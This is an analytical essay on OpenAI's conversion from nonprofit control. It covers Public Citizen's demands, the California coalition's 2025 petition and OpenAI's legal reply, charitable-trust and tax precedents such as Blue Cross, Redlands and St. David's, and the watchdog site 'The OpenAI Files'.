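Weissman modeled his remedy on the conversions of nonprofit health insurers into for-profit businesses in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. State regulators approved the move without requiring anything for charity, then decided this was a mistake. Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, refused Blue Cross's offer of $100 million, and the insurer eventually gave all its assets, worth over $3.2 billion, to two new foundations,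 the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), the health-advocacy report that Weissman cited, adds that the state hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on how to govern the foundations.

The case resembles OpenAI's in one important way. Blue Cross had put its business into a for-profit subsidiary and remained the majority owner, rather than turning itself into a company, and the state still made it pay.

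Regulators required Blue Cross to dedicate its 80% stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). That stake was easier to value than the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit because WellPoint had other shareholders and a share price. OpenAI's nonprofit had control, a small capped stake and a claim on distant profits, none of which traded on a market.

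The outcome also depended on the people involved. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, WellPoint had antagonized an important legislator and the governor, which helped Mendoza. Nevada's regulators let their Blue Cross plan merge into Colorado's without first valuing it, and the state ended up with $1.5 million for a children's health foundation. The law gave states a claim to these assets, but a state that didn't press it could lose most of the money.

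OpenAI answered the comparison in May 2025, in a letter responding to the California coalition's petition rather than to Public Citizen. In a footnote to the letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers argued that the nonprofit was not converting, because it would keep control of the company, and that the health cases had relied on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI. They cited section 5914 of the Corporations Code, which covers nonprofits that operate or control health facilities.

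The second objection does not work for Blue Cross because Mendoza approved the plan for a $3.2 billion charity before section 5914 existed. California's legislature added the section in 1996, according to the state's *Corporations Code*, and Mendoza had approved the plan the previous September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. *Stinging the Blues* traces the states' claims to an older common-law rule that when a charity changes its function, its assets must go to a purpose as close as possible to the original one. That rule is not limited to health care. OpenAI's lawyers did have a practical point, though. Blue Cross needed Mendoza's approval to convert, but no regulator had that power over an AI company, so Bonta had to rely on his general authority over charities.

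The first objection is stronger. Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101* explains that the consumer group Consumers Union counted the creation of a for-profit subsidiary as a possible conversion, and OpenAI's 2019 transaction might meet that definition. But the definition comes from model legislation written by advocates, and California's conversion law was narrower. It let a nonprofit health plan move almost all its business into a for-profit subsidiary without setting anything aside for charity, according to a Community Catalyst study quoted in Relias Media's *Despite flood of new state laws on conversions*.

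Weissman acknowledged in January 2025 that a conversion was "not exactly what OpenAI is doing." OpenAI then still planned to take control away from the nonprofit, and the comparison with Blue Cross was reasonably close. After OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, Public Citizen had to argue that this control was not real. The Blue Cross precedent was no evidence for that, so the case again depended on events from November 2023 onward.

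### A price for control

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control over the company. In Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, Weissman then addressed what the company would owe and valued the nonprofit's control at a minimum of $30 billion. He wrote that control of a company is usually worth 20% to 30% of its value, and $30 billion was 20% of the $150 billion at which investors were about to value OpenAI.

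He thought the true figure was higher because the new controllers would be free to pursue profit, which the nonprofit was not supposed to do. He also thought the nonprofit should be compensated for its right to all profits above the caps.

The calculation is rough. A control premium is the extra amount a buyer pays for shares because they come with control, and OpenAI's nonprofit had control with very few shares. The nonprofit also could not lawfully use that control to enrich itself, so control was worth much more to a buyer than to the nonprofit. That is a good reason for the nonprofit to demand a high price, but it does not determine what the price should be. In Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025), Weissman called $30 billion a baseline, and it was a reasonable opening demand.

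Weissman's request covered AGI as well as money. OpenAI had promised to stop AGI from concentrating power in a few hands, and he argued that a for-profit OpenAI should not have a monopoly on it. He proposed a board of independent experts, paid for by OpenAI, to define AGI and report to Bonta on how close the company was to building it. He saw a strong argument for transferring the technology to the State of California once OpenAI built it. At the least, he argued, California and the federal government should receive free licenses to the technology, with the right to license it to others who could use it safely.

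He called this "unorthodox and complicated," and cited no case of a state doing anything similar. But the proposal addressed a problem that a payment alone would not solve, because a charity founded to keep AGI out of a few companies' hands does not achieve that by selling its control to one of them, even for a very good price.

### A new charity to receive the money

By December, press reports suggested that OpenAI would pay the existing nonprofit. In Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, Weissman asked Bonta and Jennings to forbid such payments. He argued that the nonprofit could not bargain hard, as a charity selling its most valuable asset should, because Altman was one of its directors and would also run the company on the other side of the deal. OpenAI's board had also discussed giving Altman shares in the company.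 Bloomberg had reported a possible 7% stake, worth about $10 billion. Altman denied it, and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, said there had been no decision and no specific figure.

Weissman's best argument was that the nonprofit had given away its bargaining power before anyone had settled the price. OpenAI had reportedly promised its new investors that the company would leave the nonprofit's control within two years, and he reasoned that the nonprofit must have agreed. OpenAI later confirmed the pressure from investors in a letter to Bonta, but the nonprofit kept control, so the promise was less final than Weissman feared.

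The independent charity he proposed, or preferably several, would pay for research on AI safety, support developers committed to staying nonprofit, and give people on low incomes access to new technology. They could also fund campaigns against the market power of companies such as OpenAI, which a foundation run by OpenAI's directors would be unlikely to do. The California coalition made a similar demand the following April.

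An independent charity would still have had some conflict of interest. OpenAI was short of cash, and Weissman expected it to pay in shares, so a new charity with $30 billion of OpenAI stock would have benefited when the company did well, at least until it could sell. But its directors would not also have run OpenAI, and they could have decided for themselves when to sell.

OpenAI published its plan ten days after the letter. In response, Weissman wrote in Public Citizen's *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets' Value to Independent Charity* that the attorneys general should set the price themselves rather than rely on advisers OpenAI chose.

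### Opposition to the $100 billion stake

In May 2025, OpenAI reversed course and said its nonprofit would keep control, as the Not For Private Gain coalition, another critic of the company, had wanted. Public Citizen rejected the revised plan as a continuation of the status quo because it believed the nonprofit had never used its control. Weissman wanted the company to become fully independent after paying fair market value to a new charity, and he now thought the price might be near $100 billion.

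On September 11, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake of about that size and also keep control. Weissman wrote to both attorneys general the next day to oppose the plan, arguing that the stake might be too small. The company was worth an estimated $500 billion, partly because investors expected OpenAI to remove the caps on their returns. He said the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between that estimate and the company's value with the caps in place. If the capped value were $350 billion, for example, the nonprofit would receive $150 billion. The principle is sensible, but nobody could observe the capped value, and Weissman did not estimate it.

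His larger objection was to giving the nonprofit both the shares and control. He argued that outside shareholders would be unable to replace the company's managers and the nonprofit would be unwilling to. The final structure partly combines the two. The nonprofit holds special governance stock in addition to its ordinary shares, so it could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board (Fortune, 2026). Whether this is a defect depends on the nonprofit's directors, who, if determined, could also use that stock to put safety ahead of the share price even if every other investor objected.

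To show that the board was not determined, Weissman added more recent evidence. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulating AI was essential, but by March 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. Weissman thought only the pursuit of profit could explain the change. That is too strong, since someone could sincerely believe that one national policy would serve the public better than fifty state ones, though OpenAI's proposal also suited its business. Weissman also cited a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, both of which followed long use of ChatGPT. Bonta and Jennings had raised both cases with OpenAI a week earlier.

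Weissman still asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit or, failing that, to have the $100 billion stake go to one or more independent charities. They had done neither when the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, published that day, Weissman repeated his call for dissolution and predicted that the renamed OpenAI Foundation would never pursue a strategy that went against the company's business interests.

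## The April 2025 petition by California nonprofits and OpenAI's reply

On April 9, 2025, the California coalition sent Rob Bonta a 29-page petition about OpenAI. Like Public Citizen, the coalition wanted the nonprofit's assets to go to independent charities and pointed to the health insurers of the 1990s. But the *Petition for Attorney General Action* is closer to a draft lawsuit: it cites statutes and court decisions and lists the orders a judge should make. OpenAI's lawyers answered in a 13-page letter to Bonta on May 15. In the weeks between, OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, so the lawyers could dismiss some accusations as out of date, but most concerned things OpenAI had already done.

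The signatories mostly run foundations, unions and community groups. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation and the first to sign, said they did not oppose conversions as such and were not judging whether AI was good or bad. In KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, he said they wanted a proper accounting of the assets and "an independent entity that comes out the other end." They had little hope of help from the legislature, where a bill that would have blocked the conversion had just been amended to cover aircraft liens instead. Its sponsor's office said the original subject needed more time and study.

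OpenAI first responded that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it. Six days after the petition, the company named advisers for the nonprofit's charitable work. One was Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the California Endowment, whose current chief executive had signed the petition. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the advisers' request for ideas had gone to every petitioner.

### California's reach over a Delaware charity

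OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and courts normally apply the law of the chartering state to a corporation's internal affairs. The petitioners accepted that Delaware law governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California law governs the nonprofit's assets. They relied on an exception in *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California appeals court decision, which applies when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. They argued that California had that relationship because the nonprofit had always been headquartered there and had built up its assets there.

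The petitioners also reminded Bonta that he could summon people to testify under oath and make them produce their records. His office had already written to OpenAI in December 2024 to ask for details of the restructuring plan, the planned asset transfers and the value of the assets, CalMatters (2025) reported.

OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point. This avoided a quarrel with Attorney General Bonta, who could have sued to stop the restructuring, and left them free to make the argument in a later lawsuit. OpenAI would have had trouble denying that Bonta could investigate, since it had registered with his office as a charity. It is less certain which state's law a court would apply to the assets, and nearly all the trust cases cited in the petition are Californian.

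### What left the nonprofit in 2019

The petitioners counted the nonprofit's researchers and their work among its assets in early 2019, along with money from donors, who had given almost $50 million in the previous year alone. The work included OpenAI Gym, a widely used toolkit for testing AI systems that learn by trial and error; OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2; and GPT-2, a language model that was a forerunner of ChatGPT. When OpenAI created the capped-profit company that March, it moved its staff, research, computing resources and most of its operations there.

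The petitioners conceded that this was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, but they objected to how OpenAI had done it. They argued, among other things, that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the attorney general under section 5913 of California's Corporations Code, which requires a charity to give 20 days' notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside its regular activities. They cited no evidence that OpenAI had failed to do so.

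OpenAI replied that it had announced the transaction publicly and reported it to Bonta's office. It cited a blog post of March 11, 2019, as the announcement and an annual registration renewal, a routine form for charities, dated November 30, 2020, as the report. The renewal is the only report to the state that OpenAI cites, and it came more than 20 months after the announcement. It is evidence that OpenAI did not hide the transaction from the state, but it cannot be advance notice.

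It is unclear whether OpenAI broke section 5913. The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit had transferred "certain assets," which might mean less than substantially all of them, although that is hard to reconcile with the transfer of most of its staff and operations. A court would also have to decide whether the section covers a Delaware corporation. Even a failure to give notice would not show that the nonprofit had lost anything.

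OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit gave up its assets for a capped stake worth the assets' fair market value, according to an independent valuation the board had requested. They footnoted much of their letter, but for this claim they supplied no document, date, figure or name of the valuation firm. The petitioners had no competing valuation, and they asked Bonta to find out whether the parties had negotiated at arm's length.

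If the valuation was sound, much of the charitable-trust claim fails. Suppose a charity swaps a field for a fairly valued 10% share in the housing that a developer will build on it. If house prices then triple, the charity cannot demand the whole development, because it now owns the share rather than the field. OpenAI made essentially this argument when it told Bonta that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the company, and that nobody had diverted those. But if the field was worth a 30% share, the charity received too little in the swap. OpenAI had no large commercial product in early 2019, so an honest appraiser could have reached a valuation that now looks tiny.

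OpenAI also argued that the petitioners' cases differed from its own situation. One concerned telemarketers who raised money under false pretenses, and in two others a charity allegedly passed its assets to its own members. These are indeed very different from a sale at an appraised price. But the petitioners had cited them for the general rule that a charity's assets are held in trust, which OpenAI was willing to assume for the sake of argument.

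Some of the petitioners' other points about 2019 were weaker. They wrote that investors could receive 100 times their money before the nonprofit got any financial benefit. This overlooks the capped stake and contradicts their own statement that the nonprofit would get 2% in the meantime. They also said that the nonprofit bore the risks while investors were protected, but did not name a liability that stayed with the nonprofit. OpenAI said it had warned investors that it might never make a profit and that its duty to the mission came first.

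OpenAI argued that donations could not pay for enough computing power, writing that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as the first GPT two years earlier. The general point is convincing, but the lawyers' statement that GPT-3 cost billions of dollars to develop is not, since Microsoft had invested only $1 billion by then.

The petitioners also wanted Bonta to examine later deals, which they suspected had diluted the nonprofit's stake on poor terms. The same question came up in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and did not adequately evaluate what it received in return. Schizer assumed that the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were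 true. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, said that Schizer had no quantitative analysis to support some of his opinions, according to Local News Matters. An expert doesn't need to know the right price to criticize how a board reached a decision, but the petitioners' claim was partly about the price.

### The board's defeat in 2023

Since the 2019 transfer was acceptable only if the nonprofit was in control, the petitioners' case depended heavily on whether that control was real. Like Public Citizen, they argued that Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023 showed it was not. They added that the board had been unable to do its job even before it dismissed him, because Altman had misled the directors about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

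The petitioners got some of these events wrong. They wrote that the board had learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, but the article they cited is about ChatGPT, which came out three years later. They also claimed that "corporate insiders" had replaced the departing directors. OpenAI's list of independent directors included Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI safety. Several others came from big business but were not OpenAI insiders.

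OpenAI's lawyers defended the new board and the employees' motives. They listed improvements such as a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline, and said that Microsoft had never controlled OpenAI and had negotiated every deal at arm's length. A hotline might help a board that gets unreliable information from its chief executive, but the lawyers did not respond to the allegations that Altman had misled the directors about safety and concealed his ownership of the fund.

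In 2026 the jury in Musk's case watched recorded testimony from Natasha McCauley, a director who resigned after Altman's return. She described lies and resistance to oversight, and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and so had a reason to justify the decision. But her account matches Helen Toner's and is better evidence for the petitioners than the press articles they had to use in 2025.

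### The change to the nonprofit's purpose

In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate so that the nonprofit would seek to "distribute" its technology rather than to "open source" it. The petitioners called this an illegal diversion of assets. They relied on *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeals court ruled that a nonprofit that had run a hospital for many years could not spend its assets on medical clinics. The court said it was not the issue that clinics are also charitable and might have helped more people. The petitioners argued that OpenAI likewise could not use the donations it received before the amendment, or the products it developed with them, for a new mission.

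In their letter, OpenAI's lawyers did not answer this point. They wrote that the mission had not changed, and quoted the sentence in OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The petitioners were discussing a different document, the certificate of incorporation.

The claim is weaker than it looks, because the original certificate said that the nonprofit would seek to open source technology "when applicable," which gave OpenAI some discretion. The petitioners also saw the timing as evidence of a profit motive, since OpenAI turned away from open source just after its partnership with Microsoft began. But OpenAI had already held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, months before Microsoft invested, because it feared misuse. The petitioners mention this and accept that there are serious arguments against open-source AI. Microsoft later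 gained the exclusive ability to sell access to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI may well have had both safety and money in mind.

Assessing the argument about donations would also require tracing how the money was spent. At Musk's trial, Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant testifying for OpenAI, said he had traced Musk's donations and that all of them had gone toward the nonprofit's mission. That does not address the products those donations helped create, or other donors. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict was on Musk's claims, and Bonta was not a party, so it does not settle whether an attorney general could have brought his own claim.

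### Two percent of the profits

Finally, the petitioners claimed that OpenAI had violated its federal tax exemption by giving private investors too much of the benefit from a charity's work. They cited press reports that Microsoft would receive 75% of profits at first and 49% later, while the nonprofit would receive nothing at first and 2% later. The table applies those shares to $10 billion of profit.

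| Stage | Microsoft's part of $10 billion | The nonprofit's part | Left for other investors and employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until Microsoft recovers $13 billion | $7.5 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| Until Microsoft reaches its cap | $4.9 billion | $200 million | $4.9 billion |
| After everyone has reached their caps | Nothing | $10 billion | Nothing |

The nonprofit would receive $200 million of every $10 billion in profit during the long middle stage. The company would have to earn about $17 billion before that stage began. If Microsoft's reported cap of $92 billion includes the first $13 billion, the company would then have to earn about $161 billion more before Microsoft reached the cap. By that point the nonprofit would have received about $3.2 billion from total profits of almost $180 billion. According to press reports the petitioners cited, OpenAI did not expect any profit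 until 2029.

A January 2023 memo by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, which later came up at Musk's trial, projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. This matches the reported cap and gives it some support, but does not confirm the nonprofit's 2%.

A small share of the profits for many years, followed by all of them, is also worth more than a flat 2%. How much more depends on the estimated chance that the company will make hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI believed its optimistic 2019 forecast, the claim to profits above the caps was the nonprofit's most valuable financial asset. The restructuring replaced that claim with ordinary shares. If the restructured company paid out $10 billion to its shareholders, the nonprofit's 26% would bring in $2.6 billion, 13 times the $200 million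 it would get from a 2% share.

### Who controls a charity's joint business

Under the decisions that the petitioners cited, a charity does not lose its tax exemption because of large private profits alone. Those decisions depended mainly on control.

Thornton wrote the leading opinion for the United States Tax Court in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* in 1999. The parent of a charitable hospital in Redlands, California, had joined a for-profit company to buy 61% of a local surgery center, and had set up a new nonprofit to hold its interest. Each partner chose two of the four managing directors, so the charity's side could block a decision but could not make one alone. An affiliate of the for-profit partner ran the center for 6% of gross revenues, under a contract of at least 15 years. No agreement required anyone to put charitable aims before profit. Thornton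 wrote that a charity may have partners who earn a return on their capital, but that this one had ceded "effective control" to them, and the new nonprofit did not get its tax exemption.

The petitioners' other main precedent is *St. David's Health Care System versus United States of America* (Garza, 2003). In 1996 St. David's, a hospital charity in Austin, Texas, that was in financial difficulty, put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a national for-profit chain. The IRS later revoked the charity's tax exemption. Under the ruling, courts presume that such a partnership serves the charity's purpose if the charity keeps control, but that it serves private interests' profits if those interests have formal or effective control.

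Garza doubted that the charity's powers were as strong as they appeared. St. David's could ask to dissolve the partnership in some circumstances, and said it could use this threat to keep HCA in line. But dissolution would have barred both partners from competing in Austin for two years. HCA would have survived because it had hospitals nationwide, while St. David's operated only in Austin and would in effect have ceased to exist. HCA therefore had little reason to believe the threat. Garza also noted that the partnership's chief executive was supposed to report annually on charity care, but apparently didn't do so until the IRS began its audit. St. David's could dismiss the chief executive, but did not claim to have taken any action.

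This reasoning is the best legal support for the petitioners, although they cited the case without discussing it. If OpenAI's employees had carried out their 2023 threat to leave, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman, like the chief executive in Austin, had allegedly failed to give the board information it needed. A court that applied Garza's approach would have to ask whether the board could dismiss him in practice, as well as whether it had the legal power to do so.

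The petitioners did not mention how the case ended. Garza's court had decided only that there was enough doubt to justify a trial. In March 2004 a jury found that St. David's had not lost its exemption, as Mondaq's *Federal jury issues taxpayer favored ruling in whole hospital joint venture* explains. The government dropped its appeal, which spared the hospital almost $40 million in back taxes, interest and penalties, according to *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). The case is a good reason to investigate who controls a charity's business, but it gives little support to the petitioners' conclusion that OpenAI was "clearly in violation."

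| | Redlands | St. David's | OpenAI before its restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's financial share | 46% of the partnership with the for-profit company | 45.9% | Reportedly 2% or less until investors reach their caps |
| Charity's votes | Half | Half | All, through the nonprofit's board |
| Daily management | Partner's affiliate, for at least 15 years | HCA subsidiary, until 2050 | Executives the nonprofit's board can dismiss |
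| Written duty to the mission | None | Manager must meet standards for charitable hospitals | Mission takes precedence over profit |
| Outcome | No exemption | Jury upheld the exemption | No court ruling on its exemption |

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit had more control than either of the others. Its financial share was far smaller, but the Redlands nonprofit lost its tax case even though it received 46% of its partnership's profits, more than its share of the capital. The 2% figure therefore does not decide the tax question, and is more relevant to whether the nonprofit got a fair price in 2019 and afterwards.

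The petitioners also cited *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner*, a 1979 Tax Court decision about a nonprofit that ran est, a commercial training program, in Hawaii. The for-profit companies behind est set the nonprofit's fees, supplied its managers and could claim all its copyrighted material, including anything new it wrote, when its license ended. Although the companies had no formal power over the nonprofit, the court decided that it existed to subsidize them.

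This case fits OpenAI less well than St. David's does. Est's companies dictated terms to a nonprofit that had no power over them, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit created its company and had the legal right to run it. The petitioners claimed that investors had "operational control" over safety and access to the technology, but they did not identify a contract that gave investors this control. They would have needed to show, for example, that Microsoft could set release dates or block safety work.

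OpenAI replied that a charity may advance its mission through a business that also enriches others, provided the charity stays in control. It cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser and has had commercial partnerships with Google and Yahoo. OpenAI's description of the law is close to what Thornton and Garza wrote. The Mozilla example is less helpful because the foundation owns the whole company. Google could pay to be Firefox's search engine, but it had no shares that would rise in value if Firefox put profit first.

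At the 2026 trial OpenAI presented a better comparison. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, testified that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He also described a trust that runs a school for underprivileged children and controls the much larger Hershey candy company. Hershey does have outside shareholders, but it was a candy business before the trust received its shares, whereas OpenAI's business grew out of a charity's research. Hemel's figures are good evidence that a charity can legally have a huge company beneath it, but they don't show whether OpenAI's board was in charge of its own company.

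Another passage in OpenAI's letter unintentionally helps the petitioners. Garza had worried that St. David's needed the partnership much more than HCA did, and might have conceded too much to get it. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure, and that the rest had insisted on changes. OpenAI was explaining why the restructuring was necessary, but it was also describing a charity under pressure to give up protections for money.

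OpenAI added that the IRS, not Bonta, decides tax status, as his office had recently said when it refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf. The petitioners had partly anticipated this argument by citing a California decision in which a court used federal tax cases as a guide to state law. Bonta could therefore apply the reasoning in *Redlands* even though he could not revoke an exemption.

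### The relief sought and the change of plan

The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate thoroughly, using forensic accounting, and then file a lawsuit. They wanted the court to halt the restructuring and order a full account of everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed. They said any valuation should include the right to control OpenAI and come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February. They wanted all the assets to then go to charities independent of OpenAI.

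OpenAI called Musk's offer a sham and said it was irrelevant because control was not for sale. A rival's bid is not a neutral appraisal, but even an offer meant to cause trouble can indicate roughly what something is worth. The nonprofit eventually held shares worth about $130 billion, which was more than the petitioners' minimum, but the shares stayed with the nonprofit whose independence they doubted.

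The petitioners had devoted much of their argument to the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would no longer have controlled the PBC. They pointed out that under Delaware law, a PBC's directors owe the public no duty, and only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how the directors balance profit against public benefit. OpenAI replied in May that it was "just not true" that it proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. But it had published that proposal in December and withdrawn it only after the petition, so the petitioners had described it accurately at the time.

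The change of plan did answer this part of the petition. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It could also veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. These are stronger rights than St. David's had over its partnership, and they removed the most urgent reason for a court to step in.

In their letter, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the existing rule that the company's duty to its mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Three pages later, they explained that the directors of the new public benefit corporation would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. A nonprofit that can dismiss directors can choose people who care about the mission, but those directors would still have a legal duty to weigh it against profit rather than put it first. The letter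 did not explain how OpenAI would compensate for this change.

A promise about future control did not affect the older claims, because it could not show that the 2019 price was fair, that the new purpose was lawful or that the board had been in charge since 2023. A new right to dismiss directors would also be of little use if the pressures of 2023 could stop the board from using it.

In July 2025 two coalition leaders, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, urged Bonta to continue his investigation. In CalMatters' *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (2025), they asked which OpenAI entity owned the technology and what would happen when shareholders' interests conflicted with the public's. They also argued that deals like OpenAI's purchase of io, a hardware start-up, for nearly $6.5 billion erode the nonprofit's control because OpenAI has to sell stakes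 in the company. They were only partly right, because issuing more stock would reduce the nonprofit's share of the profits but would not affect its right to appoint directors, which did not depend on how much stock it held.

Their demands had changed along with OpenAI's plan. In April the coalition had wanted all the nonprofit's assets to go to independent charities, without saying who should then control OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy now wanted only the assets "unrelated to governance" to be transferred. The existing nonprofit would keep its power over the company, but its board would be truly independent of the company.

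## The OpenAI Files

On June 18, 2025, ten weeks after the California coalition petitioned one official, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published many of the same complaints on a website called *The OpenAI Files* (2025). The site covered the restructuring as well as Sam Altman's record as a manager, OpenAI's treatment of departing staff and its directors' outside investments.

Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year. In *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, which The Verge published on the day of the launch, Field reports that Johnston spent the final month turning it into a report. The site runs to more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. The Tech Oversight Project counted over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees.

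### Quotations from then and now

Johnston told Field that he aimed in part to point out how far OpenAI's behavior in 2025 had departed from its vision in the late 2010s. "The OpenAI Files" does this most simply by setting two OpenAI quotations side by side, labeled "Then" and "Now," with the date and source of each.

The older quotation on the front page comes from March 2019, when OpenAI announced its capped-profit company and said it had designed the company to put the mission ahead of returns for investors. The newer one comes from the plan of December 27, 2024, in which OpenAI wrote that a PBC has to balance the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. The comparison is fair because OpenAI wrote both passages and they describe two different legal duties.

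The second quotation was already somewhat out of date at the launch, though. OpenAI had revised the plan six weeks earlier, in May, and promised that the nonprofit would keep control. The revised plan kept the duty to balance interests. The two quotations alone don't show that anything had changed, but the watchdogs acknowledged in the accompanying text that the nonprofit would keep control "in some limited sense."

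Pairs of quotations can show that OpenAI changed its position, but they are poor evidence of why. It may have done so because investors wanted more money, because AI turned out to be far more expensive than its founders expected, or both. To explain the changes, "The OpenAI Files" relies on accounts from former staff, which it quotes with a link or a reference to the original.

He described the result to Field as an "archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions, but it doesn't always read like one. On the front page, the watchdogs call the restructuring "the final unmasking" of the company. Sacha Haworth, the executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, went further in the press release and accused Altman of self-dealing, repeatedly lying to directors, and refusing to spend money on product safety. The same press release lists only "potential conflicts of interest"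 among the findings, which is a weaker claim than self-dealing because it means that a director could profit from a decision, not that he used his position to do so.

Johnston also overstates the law in The Tech Oversight Project's release, where he said that OpenAI's nonprofit structure creates "a legal obligation to every reader of this report." The nonprofit's directors must serve its charitable purpose, which is to benefit humanity. An attorney general can enforce that duty, but an individual reader cannot.

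### Four sets of allegations

The OpenAI Files has four parts. The first, on the restructuring, claims that OpenAI would remove the limits on investors' returns, that the nonprofit might lose the authority to hold the company to its mission, and that investors had pressed for these changes.

The second part is about Altman's integrity. According to Filonov's summary, *The OpenAI Files* alleges that senior managers at Altman's first start-up twice asked its board to remove him, and that he was later forced out of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, amid accusations of absenteeism and putting personal enrichment first. It also alleges that he told OpenAI's board that the company's lawyers had approved an exception to the safety process when they had not, and that he falsely said that one director wanted another removed.

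The two allegations about OpenAI's board matter more to the charity than anything Altman did at earlier companies. The directors of a nonprofit that controls a large company have to rely on the chief executive for much of what they know about it. If he misreports what the lawyers approved, the directors can believe that the company followed a safety rule when it didn't. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, gave accounts of Altman's dealings with the board that support the general charge. The older stories are at best evidence of character and would be of little use to a regulator.

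In the third part, on transparency and safety, the watchdogs alleged that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety tests to meet launch dates. They also alleged that insiders had described a reckless and secretive culture, and that the company had pressed departing employees to sign away their right to criticize it.

The last part concerns conflicts of interest. The watchdogs wrote that OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in OpenAI, even if they had invested in companies that did business with it. Field saw executives' and directors' possible gains as a prominent theme of the whole site, which includes an estimate of Altman's portfolio. The watchdogs also pointed out that OpenAI had not announced that any director would stay out of the vote on the restructuring. But boards don't normally announce recusals, so a director could have stepped aside without public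 notice.

### Documents, witnesses and unnamed sources

The sources of these claims differ greatly in quality. The table lists some of the front-page quotations and how each reached the watchdogs.

| Quotation | Where it first appeared | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| The company will put its mission ahead of returns | OpenAI's announcement, March 2019 | OpenAI's own words |
| Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Jan Leike's post on Twitter, May 2024 | His own words about his own department |
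| Mira Murati was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" | *The Atlantic*, May 2025 | A reporter's account of a private remark |
| Ilya Sutskever did not want Altman to have "the finger on the button for AGI" | *The Atlantic*, May 2025 | A reporter's account of a private remark |
| Senior employees called Altman psychologically abusive | *The Washington Post*, December 2023 | A reporter's account of people it does not name |

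OpenAI's own documents support most of the first part of the dossier. They are the best evidence because the company can't deny making its announcements, though it can dispute what they mean.

Some of the named testimony is less direct than it appears on the site. The watchdogs printed the statements of Leike, Murati and Sutskever in the same format, with each person's name and former job. Leike chose to publish his. According to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, the words of Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever, its former chief scientist, come from an article by the journalist Karen Hao about things they said to colleagues in 2023. These remarks may well be accurate, but they either passed through at least one other person before reaching Hao or came from a conversation that outsiders cannot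 check.

Press reports that rely on unnamed people are harder to assess. OpenAI's exit agreements gave former employees a strong reason to stay anonymous, so anonymity is not evidence that a story is false. But readers cannot tell whether three articles rely on three employees or the same one. The more than 200 sources are not all independent, since many news reports in such a collection will cover the same events.

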